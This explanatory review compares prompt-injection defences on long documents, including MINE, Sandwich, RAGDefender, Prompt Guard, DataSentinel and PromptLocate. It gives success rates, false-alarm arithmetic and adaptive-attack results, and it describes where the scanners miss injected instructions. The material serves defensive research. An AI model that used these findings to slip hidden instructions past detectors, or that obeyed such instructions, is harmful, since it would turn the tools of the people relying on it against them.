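Of the 900 questions, 694 passed the checks. The long texts average 4,032 words (4,927 tokens), about half the length of a 10,000-token research paper. The short set contains only the 694 questions that also have a long version, so a difference in results between the two sets can't be due to one having harder questions.

The researchers ran five standard attacks on three open models. One attack is the bare instruction, three use older tricks, and the newest, TopicAttack, leads up to the instruction with a natural-looking conversation. For each contaminated text, they recorded whether the model answered the user's question correctly (accuracy) and whether it did what the attacker wanted (ASR). With the bare instruction in a short text, Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 45 per cent and an ASR of 79 per cent, so at least 24 per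 cent of its responses answered the question correctly and also did what the attacker wanted.

### Attack success at both lengths

The table shows the ASR in per cent, averaged over the five attacks, for the short and then the long version. Four of the defences are prompt-based. Reminder and Instructional place warnings before the text, Spotlight uses delimiters, and Sandwich repeats the user's question after the text. RAGDefender is a filter that deletes suspicious passages.

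| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 → 87.4 | 70.5 → 75.5 | 76.5 → 73.5 |
| Reminder | 89.8 → 85.5 | 43.1 → 81.4 | 70.5 → 71.4 |
| Instructional | 85.9 → 87.5 | 51.1 → 80.4 | 64.7 → 59.2 |
| Spotlight | 74.4 → 61.8 | 56.6 → 58.0 | 61.2 → 52.2 |
| Sandwich | 61.6 → 52.2 | 29.4 → 25.5 | 32.6 → 27.7 |
| RAGDefender | 83.1 → 87.0 | 52.3 → 81.0 | 68.7 → 66.1 |

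Without a defence, longer contexts made little difference to the ASR, which rose by five points on one model, fell by three on another and stayed the same on the third. More than half of the five-point rise came from a single attack, which went from 43 to 58 per cent. Two of the other attacks already succeeded against that model more than 96 per cent of the time in short contexts, so their rates could hardly rise further.

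Longer contexts did more harm to the answers. The accuracy of the undefended Llama models fell from 23.1 to 9.3 per cent and from 39.4 to 29.9 per cent, though Qwen3-30B's rose slightly. The attack may not be the cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened ordinary test questions to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space. Phan and colleagues report accuracy on clean texts only for the short version, so their results can't separate the effect of length from that of the attack.

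They also publish only averages. A paired test can show how many questions changed from safe to unsafe when the text grew, and how many changed the other way. The average could stay at 87 per cent even if many questions changed in each direction.

### Warnings before the text, questions after it

On Llama-3.1-70B, Reminder and Instructional worked moderately well on short texts and not at all on long ones. With Reminder, the ASR on long texts was even higher than with no defence. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the warning makes up a smaller part of a longer prompt. But on Qwen3-30B, Instructional lowered the ASR by 12 points on short texts and by 14 on long ones, although dilution should have affected that model too. On Llama-3.2-3B, neither warning had any real effect even on short texts, so there was no protection to lose on longer ones.

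Sandwich did slightly better on long texts with all three models. Its repeated question also makes up a smaller part of a longer prompt, but it always comes immediately before the answer, while Reminder ends up about 5,000 tokens away from the answer. Position may therefore explain the difference better than dilution.

Several studies without attacks had similar results. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) found that instructions placed before a text lose more of their effect as the text grows than instructions placed after it. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, asked models science questions after a long series of exchanges on other subjects. They gave the task description either only at the beginning or again just before the question. With 64,000 tokens in total, GPT-4o answered 35.5 per cent of the questions correctly when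 the description came only at the beginning and 51.0 per cent when it was repeated, compared with 52.4 per cent when there were no earlier exchanges.

One possible reason is that most language models process text in one direction, so no token can take account of later ones, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) point out in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. A question at the start of a prompt can influence how the model reads the document, but the model's representation of the question contains nothing from the document. A second copy at the end can draw on everything before it. The researchers found that repeating the whole prompt improved popular models' answers when the models did not reason first.

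Sandwich is still a weak defence, letting through a quarter to a half of the attacks on long texts. Its average on Llama-3.1-70B combines two opposite trends. The bare instruction succeeded less often in long texts than in short ones (4.5 per cent, down from 15.6), while one of the older tricks succeeded about twice as often (32.9 per cent, up from 16.0).

Longer contexts did not consistently help the attacker. Across four prompt-based defences on three models, the ASR fell with length in seven of the twelve combinations and rose in five. In the LongPIBench length test, length also made almost no difference for an undefended model, but prompt-based defences failed even on abstracts, and Meta SecAlign lost its protection on full papers. Liu and colleagues used the authority attack, which may have been too strong for a warning or a repeated request at any length. In both studies, length mattered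 mainly through its effect on particular defences, and that effect depended on the model.

### RAGDefender and the single injection

With RAGDefender, the ASR on Llama-3.1-70B also rose sharply with context length, from 52 to 81 per cent. Kim, Lee and Koo designed RAGDefender (*Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, 2025) to counter attacks like PoisonedRAG, in which several false passages agree with one another. It divides the retrieved passages into groups to estimate how many are false, then removes those that most resemble one another. When false passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one, it reduced the ASR on Gemini from 89 to 2 per cent.

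A single injected instruction may not resemble anything else in the text, and sentences that do resemble each other may be about the same subject. Phan and colleagues adapted RAGDefender to this setting. Llama-3.1-70B was less accurate with RAGDefender than with no defence at both lengths, which suggests that RAGDefender deleted useful text. They attribute the decline on long texts to the larger number of candidates, since RAGDefender does not take the user's question into account.

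RAGDefender did much better on InjecAgent, where the injected instruction is in a tool's output. Its ASR was 0.04 per cent on Qwen3-30B and 0.99 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B. A tool's output is short and has few fields, so injected text is easier to distinguish. RAGDefender can therefore perform very well or very badly depending on the text around the instruction.

### INDIRECT-PIA: no successful attacks, few answers

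Phan and colleagues call the trained filter from *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* INDIRECT-PIA. A detector first checks the whole document. If it flags the document, the filter removes the suspected instruction in one of two ways. It can run the detector on each sentence and delete the flagged ones. Or it can have a second model copy out the suspected instruction, then delete the longest stretch of the document that matches the copy.

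The filter worked well in its developers' own tests on short documents. The Combined attack, placed at the end, succeeded against an undefended Llama-3-8B in 83.0 per cent of cases. Deleting sentences reduced this to 0.1 per cent, and deleting the copied stretch reduced it to 3.4 per cent. The rate was 14.8 per cent with Sandwich and 65.0 per cent with a warning.

The detector raised no false alarms on clean SQuAD paragraphs, which resembled its training data, but it wrongly flagged 12.4 per cent of clean documents from TriviaQA, which has messier web text. The model's accuracy on clean documents still hardly changed, because the removal step rarely deleted the sentence with the answer. A false alarm does less harm when the system deletes a sentence than when it withholds the whole document.

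In Phan and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate with INDIRECT-PIA was zero for every model, attack and length. Accuracy was between 65 and 89 per cent for four of the five attacks, but under TopicAttack it fell to between 4 and 18 per cent on short texts and between 20 and 26 per cent on long ones. On clean short paragraphs, an undefended Llama-3.1-70B answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

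The filter evidently stopped TopicAttack by removing much more than the instruction, including the text the model needed to answer the question. TopicAttack adds text that leads up to its instruction, which probably makes it hard for the detector to tell where the document ends and the attack begins. Judged by ASR alone, the filter looks like perfect protection, as would a scanner that flags everything.

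MELON, a defence for agents, has a similar problem. It runs the model a second time with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the model does the same thing anyway. With MELON, the ASR on long texts was 11 to 21 per cent, but all three models were less accurate than with no defence.

### How MINE selects sentences

MINE keeps the parts of a text that best match the user's question and discards the rest, on the assumption that an injected instruction is usually about something else. It doesn't look for attacks and needs no training on examples of them.

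It begins by splitting the text into sentences and merging short ones until each *span* has at least 50 characters. An embedding model then turns the question and each span into vectors of length 1, as in document retrieval. MINE looks for spans that are relevant to the question as a group and similar to one another. For a group of spans with vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, let m be their average, rescaled to length 1, and let s be the cosine similarity between m and the question. Then

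relevance = −½ log(1 − s²)

variance = the average of |eᵢ − m|² over the group

score = relevance − α × variance

where α is set to 0.4. The relevance formula comes from information theory. *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and for two normally distributed quantities with correlation s it equals −½ log(1 − s²). MINE uses the cosine similarity in place of the correlation. In practice the term is a rescaled similarity score that is zero when s is zero and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

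Suppose an employee asks how many days of holiday staff can carry over, and the question's vector is (1, 0). The text has three spans, and MINE is to keep two:

- A says that staff can carry over five days, with the vector (0.96, 0.28).
- B says that they must use these days by the end of March, with the vector (0.8, 0.6).
- C asks AI assistants to add a pancake recipe, with the vector (0, 1).

For A and B, the average is (0.88, 0.44), with length 0.984. The similarity to the question is therefore s = 0.88 / 0.984 = 0.894, and the relevance is −½ log(1 − 0.8) = 0.80. The other pairs work the same way.

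| Pair | Relevance | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| A and C | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| B and C | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Adding the pancake sentence makes a pair less relevant and more varied, so A and B win easily.

Checking every group is impossible for a long text, because n spans form 2ⁿ groups. MINE therefore replaces the choice between keeping and dropping with a weight wᵢ for each span. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The average becomes a weighted one, and the score becomes

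L(w) = −½ log(1 − s²) − α Σ wᵢ |eᵢ − m|²

All weights start at 1/n. MINE then takes 20 small steps, each in the direction that increases L fastest, and after each step it adjusts the weights so they still meet the two conditions. With the published settings, the three weights in the example go from 0.33 each to 0.48 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.12 for C.

Finally, MINE keeps the k spans with the largest weights. It puts the heaviest first because models can overlook facts in the middle of a text. It then gives the model these spans, the question, and an instruction to answer only from the spans.

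On short texts with Llama-3.2-3B, adding the variance term reduced the average ASR from 12.0 per cent with relevance alone (α = 0) to 0.5 per cent with α = 0.4. Phan and colleagues also tried keeping only the five spans most similar to the question, which gave an ASR of 7.6 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B and 10.6 per cent on Qwen3-30B, compared with about 0.5 per cent for MINE. They chose α based on results on Inj-SQuAD, the same questions they used for the final comparison, so the comparison may slightly overstate MINE's performance.

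### MINE's accuracy and speed

The next table shows the results in per cent for the short and then the long version, again averaged over the five attacks.

| Model | Accuracy, Sandwich | Accuracy, INDIRECT-PIA | Accuracy, MINE | ASR, MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.9 → 52.8 | 66.3 → 62.5 | 84.3 → 80.8 | 0.46 → 1.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.2 → 69.9 | 69.0 → 72.1 | 91.9 → 89.3 | 0.55 → 0.43 |
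| Qwen3-30B | 60.0 → 59.6 | 63.4 → 63.5 | 89.8 → 85.6 | 0.46 → 0.69 |

MINE had the highest average accuracy on every model at both context lengths, and it kept the attack success rate below 2 per cent. It barely lowered accuracy on clean short texts, where Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.2 per cent with MINE and 92.5 per cent without it.

MINE was fast on long texts because the model had less to read. With Llama-3.1-70B, a clean long text took 0.78 seconds with MINE, 1.13 with Sandwich and 2.06 with INDIRECT-PIA, including the time to answer. Under TopicAttack, MINE took 0.75 seconds and the other two took between 3.6 and 4. Sandwich slowed down because the model often obeyed the attacker and wrote long responses. On clean short texts, where there is little to cut, Sandwich was slightly faster than MINE.

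### A test tailored to MINE

Phan and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew MINE's method and all its settings. They used Llama-3.1-70B and the same questions at both context lengths.

| Defence | Accuracy, short → long | ASR, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 → 2.9 | 90.2 → 98.9 |
| Reminder | 40.1 → 2.7 | 61.1 → 98.3 |
| Sandwich | 80.0 → 58.5 | 16.3 → 39.8 |
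| INDIRECT-PIA | 6.2 → 23.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MINE | 85.5 → 65.1 | 4.8 → 23.2 |

Here the longer text clearly favoured the attacker. MINE's ASR was almost five times as high on long texts as on short ones, and its accuracy was 20 points lower. Sandwich had improved with length under the standard attacks, but here it let through more than twice as many attacks on long texts.

MINE had the best combination of accuracy and ASR under this attack, and Phan and colleagues call it the only usable defence. But the attack still succeeded almost a quarter of the time, which is a serious problem for any system that can send emails or change files. Sandwich also did nearly as well as MINE on accuracy, and far better than the other alternatives. Because the attack targeted MINE, the figures for the other defences don't show how well they would work against an attacker who had studied them.

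### What changes besides length

Phan and colleagues say their pairs isolate the effect of length. The questions and answers stay the same, but other things change besides the number of words.

MINE's own settings are one of them, since it keeps 5 spans of a short text and 40 of a long one. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) reports that SQuAD paragraphs average about five sentences, so in the short version MINE drops little besides the injection. If a paragraph has only three or four sentences, the five spans have room for a one-sentence injection too. Some of the protection on short texts may therefore come from the final instruction to use only the evidence, which the published ablations did not test separately. In the long version, if a sentence averages 20 to 25 words, 40 spans are a fifth to a quarter of the text. That leaves more room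 for the answer and for an injection, which may account for part of the higher ASR in the adaptive test. Running the long version with several values of k would show how much.

The sentence with the answer also moves from anywhere in the original paragraph to near the middle of the long version, where some models have trouble finding facts. This could contribute to the lower accuracy of defences that pass on the whole text. MINE avoids the problem by moving relevant spans to the front.

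Almost all of the added text is machine-written, while the sentence with the answer comes from Wikipedia. Some search models rank machine-written text higher than human text with the same meaning, and MINE's embedding model might too. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured this preference on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, using a scale from −1 (only machine text at the top) to 1 (only human text). BGE, the model family that includes MINE's embedding model, scored between −0.15 and 0.06. A preference this small and inconsistent probably had little effect on the results. If anything, a preference for machine text would have made it harder for MINE to keep the human-written answer.

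A bigger concern is how tidy the added text is. GPT-5.4-mini wrote fluent encyclopedic prose on a single topic, so it has few of the reminders, requests and changes of subject that fill a real email thread. This could make an injected instruction stand out more than it would in an ordinary long document. Adding human-written text to some of the pairs and blank space to others, as Du and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

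The choice of questions also favours MINE, because a filter that keeps the most relevant sentences is almost perfectly suited to questions that one or a few sentences can answer. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering* examined 50 SQuAD questions and found that one sentence was enough for 92 per cent of those that could be answered. LC-Inj-SQuAD is more selective still, since it discards every question that the extracted sentence or sentences can't answer alone.

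It is much less suited to summaries and reviews. A request to list a paper's strengths and weaknesses doesn't match any particular sentence, and a reviewer who sees only a quarter of the paper could miss an important flaw. Relevance is also a weaker clue to who wrote a sentence when the attacker wants to influence the judgement the user asked for, as in LongPIBench. Phan and colleagues did not test MINE on either task.

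They did test it on tool outputs in InjecAgent, where it reduced the attack success rate from 98.8 to 0.12 per cent on Qwen3-30B and from 96.5 to 2.06 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B. For this, they had to split the output at commas between data fields, keep up to 80 per cent of the spans instead of a fixed number, and leave them in their original order. On Llama-3.1-70B, the share of responses in a usable format fell from 98.8 to 90.2 per cent. They also warn that the standard version needs well-formed prose, because in code or tables a single span can contain both an injected instruction and legitimate content.

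## Scanning a document in segments

MINE discards most of a text without deciding whether any of it is malicious. A scanner has to decide this, and many scanners can't read a long document all at once. Splitting the document into segments solves that problem, but each segment adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why small scanners read 512 tokens

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes two openly available scanners, one with 86 million parameters and one with 22 million. Each labels a text as benign or malicious, and neither can process more than 512 tokens (about 300 to 400 English words) at a time.

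Both are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft models based on Google's BERT (2018). BERT's training texts had at most 512 tokens, and many later models of this kind kept the same limit. A model trained only on short texts has not learned to handle longer ones.

A short window also saves computation. These models compare every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. One pass over 20,000 tokens would take 20,000², or 400 million comparisons, while 40 segments of 512 tokens take 40 × 512², or about 10.5 million.

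On an A100 GPU, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model classifies 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller one in 19.3. At those speeds, scanning 20,000 tokens one segment after another takes 3.7 seconds with the larger model and 0.8 with the smaller. Scanning a million tokens takes about three minutes with the larger model and 38 seconds with the smaller, or less if several segments run at once.

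Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta's *Model Card* for the first Prompt Guard recommended filtering outside content more strictly, using a separate "injection" label. Meta dropped that label from version 2 because it proved too broad to be useful. Under the new definition, the sixth problem on Howard's algebra quiz would count as benign.

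### What happens to the rest of the document

The simplest way to handle a document that exceeds the window is truncation, which leaves everything after the first 512 tokens unchecked.

The alternative is to cut the document into segments, scan each one and flag the document if any segment is flagged. Meta recommends this in *Llama Prompt Guard 2* and suggests scanning the segments in parallel. The segments can also overlap, like passages in document retrieval.

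Some commercial scanners accept longer texts. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that checks prompts, answers and documents for injections and other problems. Google Cloud gives the service's limit for injection detection as 65,536 tokens, which is enough for most research papers but less than 7 per cent of a million-token context window. Other versions of Google Cloud's documentation give limits of 10,000 and 2,000 tokens, so the limit seems to have risen over time.

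If the service finds an injection in a text that exceeds the limit, it reports a match. If it finds none, it returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of a clean result, and the application must either block the text or let it through. Blocking every such text would make long documents unusable, while letting them through leaves part of them unchecked. An application that looks only for reported matches would let them through even if nobody chose that policy. When the limit was 2,000 tokens, the problem was harder to notice because Google Cloud returned no error for longer texts and detection became less accurate.

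A developer can split a longer text into several requests. Their false alarm rates then combine as they do for 512-token segments.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean segments, and that a false alarm in one segment makes a false alarm in another neither more nor less likely. A clean document with n segments passes only if the scanner passes all of them, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The false positive rate for whole documents is therefore

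FPR = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows this rate for segments of 512 tokens.

| Document length | Segments | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 20,000 tokens | 40 | 33% | 4% |
| 100,000 tokens | 196 | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1,954 | almost 100% | 86% |

One per cent is a realistic value for p because Meta uses it when reporting Prompt Guard 2's recall. At that rate, its larger version caught 97.5 per cent of English attacks and its smaller version caught 88.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the first Prompt Guard. The test used jailbreaks, in which users attack the model directly, so the figures may not hold for instructions hidden in documents.

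To keep the FPR at 1 per cent for a 20,000-token document, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean segment in 4,000. For a million-token document, it could flag only one in 194,000. A developer can get closer to these rates by raising the score needed to flag a segment, but this also lowers recall. Google Cloud offers three thresholds and warns that the most sensitive has a high risk of false positives. For injection detection, it recommends starting with the middle threshold, or with the least sensitive for products like Gemini Enterprise.

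The independence assumption probably makes the table too pessimistic. Segments of the same document resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster. A paper about prompt injection, for example, may quote attacks on every page. Suppose one document in 20 has false alarms in a fifth of its segments and the others have none. The average p is still 1 per cent, but only 5 per cent of 40-segment documents are flagged, instead of 33. However the false alarms are distributed, the FPR for documents lies between p and np, which here means between 1 and 40 per cent. The scanner would still flag almost all of the security researcher's papers.

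Flagging a document because of any one segment also inflates recall. Suppose a scanner catches 80 per cent of segments with an injected instruction and p is 1 per cent. In a document with 40 segments, one of them contaminated, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.2 × 0.99³⁹ = 0.86

The extra six percentage points come from false alarms on clean segments of the same document. Recall exceeds the false positive rate by 79 points for a single segment but by only 53 for the whole document.

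Requiring two flagged segments would reduce the false positive rate in this example from 33 to 6 per cent. But it would also reduce recall from 86 to 27 per cent, because a short injected instruction usually occupies only one segment.

### The price of overlap

With a window of w tokens and an overlap of o, each segment after the first covers w − o new tokens. A document of L tokens needs (L − o) / (w − o) segments, rounded up. For long documents, the overlap multiplies the work by about w / (w − o). The next table applies the formula to a document of 20,000 tokens, using the speed of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and p = 1 per cent.

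| Overlap | Segments | Time, one after another | FPR if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3.7 s | 33% |
| 128 tokens | 52 | 4.8 s | 41% |
| 256 tokens | 78 | 7.2 s | 54% |
| 384 tokens | 154 | 14.2 s | 79% |

The last column is even more likely to be too high than in the previous table, because overlapping segments share text and often trigger the same false alarm. Scanning overlapping segments unavoidably takes longer, but any instruction no longer than the overlap will appear whole in at least one segment.

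### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Larger language models can also work as scanners, and their windows are much longer than 512 tokens. *Known-answer detection* gives such a model a simple task with a known answer and checks whether the document distracts it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, trace the idea to a 2022 social media post. It has three steps:

1. The system generates a random key, for example seven characters long.
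2. It asks the model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document.
3. If the key is missing from the answer, the system flags the document.

An injected instruction that takes control of the model stops it from repeating the key, so the system treats a missing key as a sign of an attack. But the model can also omit the key for other reasons, and the system can't distinguish those cases from attacks. In a long document, the request to repeat the key is thousands of tokens away from the answer, which tends to make the model less likely to follow it. Length may therefore cause false alarms instead of missed attacks with this method.

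DataSentinel uses the same test with a version of Mistral-7B trained for it. The training alternates between two steps for several rounds. The first step generates contaminated texts on which the current model still repeats the key. The second trains the model to leave out the key for those texts and repeat it for clean ones. Jia and colleagues found that DataSentinel rarely misjudged a whole document on the short texts of Open-Prompt-Injection.

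### Seven scanners on LongPIBench

Liu and colleagues tested nine scanners on LongPIBench with the authority attack. Seven check the text or the answer it produces, and the other two use a model's attention or internal features. One of the seven, EVD, classifies a text by its embedding vector. Two others are classifiers based on DeBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives the FPR and recall on synthetic documents.

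| Scanner | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, EVD | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DistilBERT, known-answer detection | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| DataSentinel | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 1.00 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.04 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.95 |

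Four of the seven scanners each gave every document the same verdict. DataSentinel gave nearly every paper and résumé the same verdict, but did better on code.

The first Prompt Guard had the best results overall, although it missed nearly every contaminated email. Version 2 caught almost everything but flagged 41 to 95 per cent of clean documents. That false alarm rate is surprising because Meta had changed the training partly to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. In Meta's own test on AgentDojo, the larger version 2 model prevented 81.2 per cent of attacks with a 3 per cent loss of utility, compared with 67.6 per cent for version 1.

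Results on the real documents were similar. Prompt Guard caught 67 per cent of contaminated résumés without a false alarm, but none of the contaminated emails. Prompt Guard 2 flagged every email, clean or contaminated. DataSentinel's false positive rate ranged from 63 per cent on code to 100 per cent on papers.

Liu and colleagues do not say how they gave these documents to scanners with a 512-token window. They introduce a separate segmentation test by noting that scanners may struggle with the entire input at once, which suggests the main test did not use segments. If the software truncated the documents, a scanner would have received the same text from the clean and contaminated versions whenever the injection came after the cutoff. It would then have flagged both equally often, as the DeBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers did. The two classifiers' results may therefore be weak evidence of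 how well they detect injected instructions.

Truncation can't explain all the results in the table. Prompt Guard flagged 38 per cent of contaminated papers and 4 per cent of clean ones, so it must have processed at least some of the injections. Known-answer detection and DataSentinel use models with longer windows, and their false alarms fit the idea that a long text makes the model fail to repeat the key. Checking the models' answers to clean documents would show whether this happened.

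### Smaller segments

In the segmentation test, Liu and colleagues cut each document into segments of equal length and flagged the document if the scanner flagged any segment. They repeated this for several segment lengths. For most scanners, shorter segments led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, and no scanner balanced the two well at any length.

A 30-token instruction makes up 6 per cent of a 512-token segment but 23 per cent of a 128-token one, so it should be easier to detect in the smaller segment. But smaller segments also create more chances for a false positive, because a 12,000-token paper has 24 segments of 512 tokens or 94 of 128. If the false positive rate per segment stays at 1 per cent, the rate for the whole document rises from 21 to 61 per cent. The rate per segment could also increase, because a shorter segment gives the scanner less context for judging a harmless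 instruction.

Segments can also be too small for a scanner to judge correctly. When Jia and colleagues applied DataSentinel to fragments of contaminated texts, it missed 81 per cent of the contaminated fragments, though it rarely misjudged whole texts. Some fragments contained only part of an instruction, and others contained data for the attacker's task, such as a sentence to classify, but no instruction. DataSentinel thus worked on short texts, but not on a research paper or on sentence fragments.

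### Prompt Guard and DataSentinel on LongBench

Geng and colleagues ran a similar test on LongBench for their PISanitizer paper, inserting the Combined attack at random places in the text. DataSentinel flagged every document in all six datasets, clean or contaminated. Prompt Guard flagged no clean documents but missed most of the attacks.

| Dataset | Prompt Guard's recall |
|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.04 |
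| Questions across several documents | 0.13 |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.07 |
| Summaries of news stories | 0.50 |
| Code completion | 0.16 |
| Matching a summary to a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.01 |

These rates are low for an attack that explicitly asks the model to ignore earlier instructions, which Prompt Guard is meant to detect. Truncation could explain them. If a scanner reads only the first 512 tokens of a text with 4,000 to 20,000, a randomly placed instruction falls within them 3 to 13 per cent of the time. Prompt Guard's recall on five of the datasets was similar, at 1 to 16 per cent. Its recall on the news stories doesn't fit this explanation unless the stories were much shorter than the stated range. The paper's main text doesn't describe how the scanner received long inputs, so the cause is uncertain.

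The scanners' errors carry over to any defence that depends on them. Geng and colleagues combined each scanner with AttnTrace, which finds the text responsible for a model's answer, and removed that text from flagged documents. On questions across several documents, the score was 0.59 with no attack and no defence. With DataSentinel it fell to 0.40 because the system removed useful text from clean documents. Prompt Guard left the score at 0.59, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 0.56, compared with 0.66 without a defence.

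### Deleting segments instead of blocking documents

A system can delete the flagged segments and keep the rest of the document, as one version of INDIRECT-PIA does. With p = 1 per cent, it deletes an average of 1 per cent of a clean document, whether the document has 40 segments or 1,954. A user who asks about a single fact loses the segment that contains it 1 per cent of the time, whereas blocking would withhold a third of all 20,000-token documents. However, a false alarm on another segment can lead a blocking system to stop an injected instruction by luck, while deletion removes the instruction only if the scanner flags the segment that contains it.

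Jia and colleagues compared INDIRECT-PIA's segment removal with PromptLocate on Open-Prompt-Injection. They scored each method on how closely the text it identified matched the actual injection, with 1 being a perfect match. Under the Combined attack, segment removal scored 0.53 and PromptLocate scored 0.97.

The attacks in this benchmark often include data, such as a review that the model should classify for the attacker. Segment removal can leave this data behind because its scanner looks for instructions. The leftover data lowers the score but does little harm without the instruction. The two methods differ less in how well they stop the attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's performance on the attacker's task fell from 0.50 to 0.13 with segment removal and to 0.07 with PromptLocate. Even perfect removal doesn't always bring this measure to zero, because a model can give the attacker's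 answer by chance.

### How PromptLocate works

PromptLocate runs after a scanner has flagged a document. Suppose a staff handbook contains a hidden request to translate a poem, followed by the poem itself. PromptLocate tries to remove both in three steps.

PromptLocate splits a document into segments by comparing the embedding vectors of neighbouring words within each sentence. It starts a new segment where their cosine similarity falls below a threshold, which Jia and colleagues set to 0 after trying five values. In one test, the average segment had 10.8 words. Unlike splitting by sentence, this method can separate an injection from clean text in the same sentence.

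**Finding the instruction.** The second step uses a version of DataSentinel that Jia and colleagues trained on an additional 500 clean and 500 contaminated segments. Even this version missed 63 per cent of contaminated segments when given them one at a time. PromptLocate therefore gives it groups of segments that all start at the beginning of the document, and looks for the shortest group that DataSentinel flags. The last segment in that group triggered the flag.

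A binary search finds this segment without trying every group. Suppose the handbook has eight segments and the request to translate the poem is in the sixth:

| Segments checked | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | clean | the instruction comes later |
| 1 to 6 | flagged | it is in segment 5 or 6 |
| 1 to 5 | clean | it is in segment 6 |

Finding a segment that contains malicious instructions takes three checks in a document of eight segments and about ten in a document of a thousand. PromptLocate then sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the scanner classifies the remaining text as clean.

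**Finding the data.** The poem contains no instruction to the model, so the scanner is likely to miss it. PromptLocate instead tests whether the segments after the instruction fit the rest of the document. Let C be the user's request and the clean text before the instruction, D the segments that might be injected data, and R the text after them. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates

score = log P(R | C) − log P(R | C, D)

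P(R | C) is the probability that the model would continue C with R. If the next paragraph of the handbook is about sick leave, it is a more likely continuation of the previous paragraph than of a poem, so the score is positive. If including the poem made R a thousand times less likely, the score would be log 1,000, or about 6.9.

To find D, PromptLocate tries longer and longer stretches of text. It stops at the first one that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that the scanner classifies as clean. If no stretch meets both conditions, it removes everything up to the next flagged instruction or the end of the document.

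### PromptLocate on short texts

On Open-Prompt-Injection, the text that PromptLocate identified closely matched the actual injection, with scores from 0.94 to 0.98 across seven attacks. The match was still close under eight adaptive attacks, with scores from 0.86 to 0.96. Removing the identified text usually let the model do the user's task again. Its accuracy at judging sentiment was 0.94 without an attack, 0.40 with one and 0.88 after the removal.

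Searching in groups helped most with the standard version of DataSentinel, raising its match score under the Combined attack from 0.55 to 0.92. The version with additional training already scored 0.96 with single segments, and grouping raised that only to 0.97.

A scanner that judges each segment alone can miss meaning spread over several segments. In a test on product reviews, where each review was one segment, the specially trained scanner missed 32 per cent of the contaminated reviews and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of the clean ones when it judged each review alone. With the group search, these rates fell to 2 and 1 per cent.

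Jia and colleagues measured an average running time of 11 seconds on a modest GPU and 5.8 seconds on an H100. On the modest GPU, a text of 76 words took 10.1 seconds and one of 356 words took 22 seconds. Because of the binary search, the time only about doubled for a text almost five times as long. If this trend continued, a 10,000-word document would take about two minutes.

### PromptLocate on long texts

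Scanning took much longer on LongBench, where Geng and colleagues measured an average of 761 seconds per clean input on an H100, including the time to generate the model's answer. At that speed, one H100 would take 217 days to scan the submissions to ICML 2026, compared with about 19 days for PhantomLint on a laptop.

Geng and colleagues attribute the delay to the large number of segments that PromptLocate has to classify. False alarms probably add to it. If the scanner flags a clean document, the binary search still returns a segment, because it is designed for documents that contain an injection. PromptLocate removes that segment and searches again, stopping only when the scanner no longer flags the remaining text. DataSentinel flagged every clean LongBench document, so this may have happened many times. Contaminated inputs took less time than clean ones, at 634 seconds under the Combined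 attack, which also suggests that most of the work was unrelated to finding an injection.

Repeated removal would also explain why PromptLocate did so badly on the clean Wikipedia task, since the model can't identify a paragraph that is no longer there. Scores on other clean inputs also fell, from 0.32 to 0.09 for questions about research papers and from 0.42 to 0.24 for code completion. The score for summaries of government reports fell less, from 0.34 to 0.29, perhaps because the same points appear in several places in a report.

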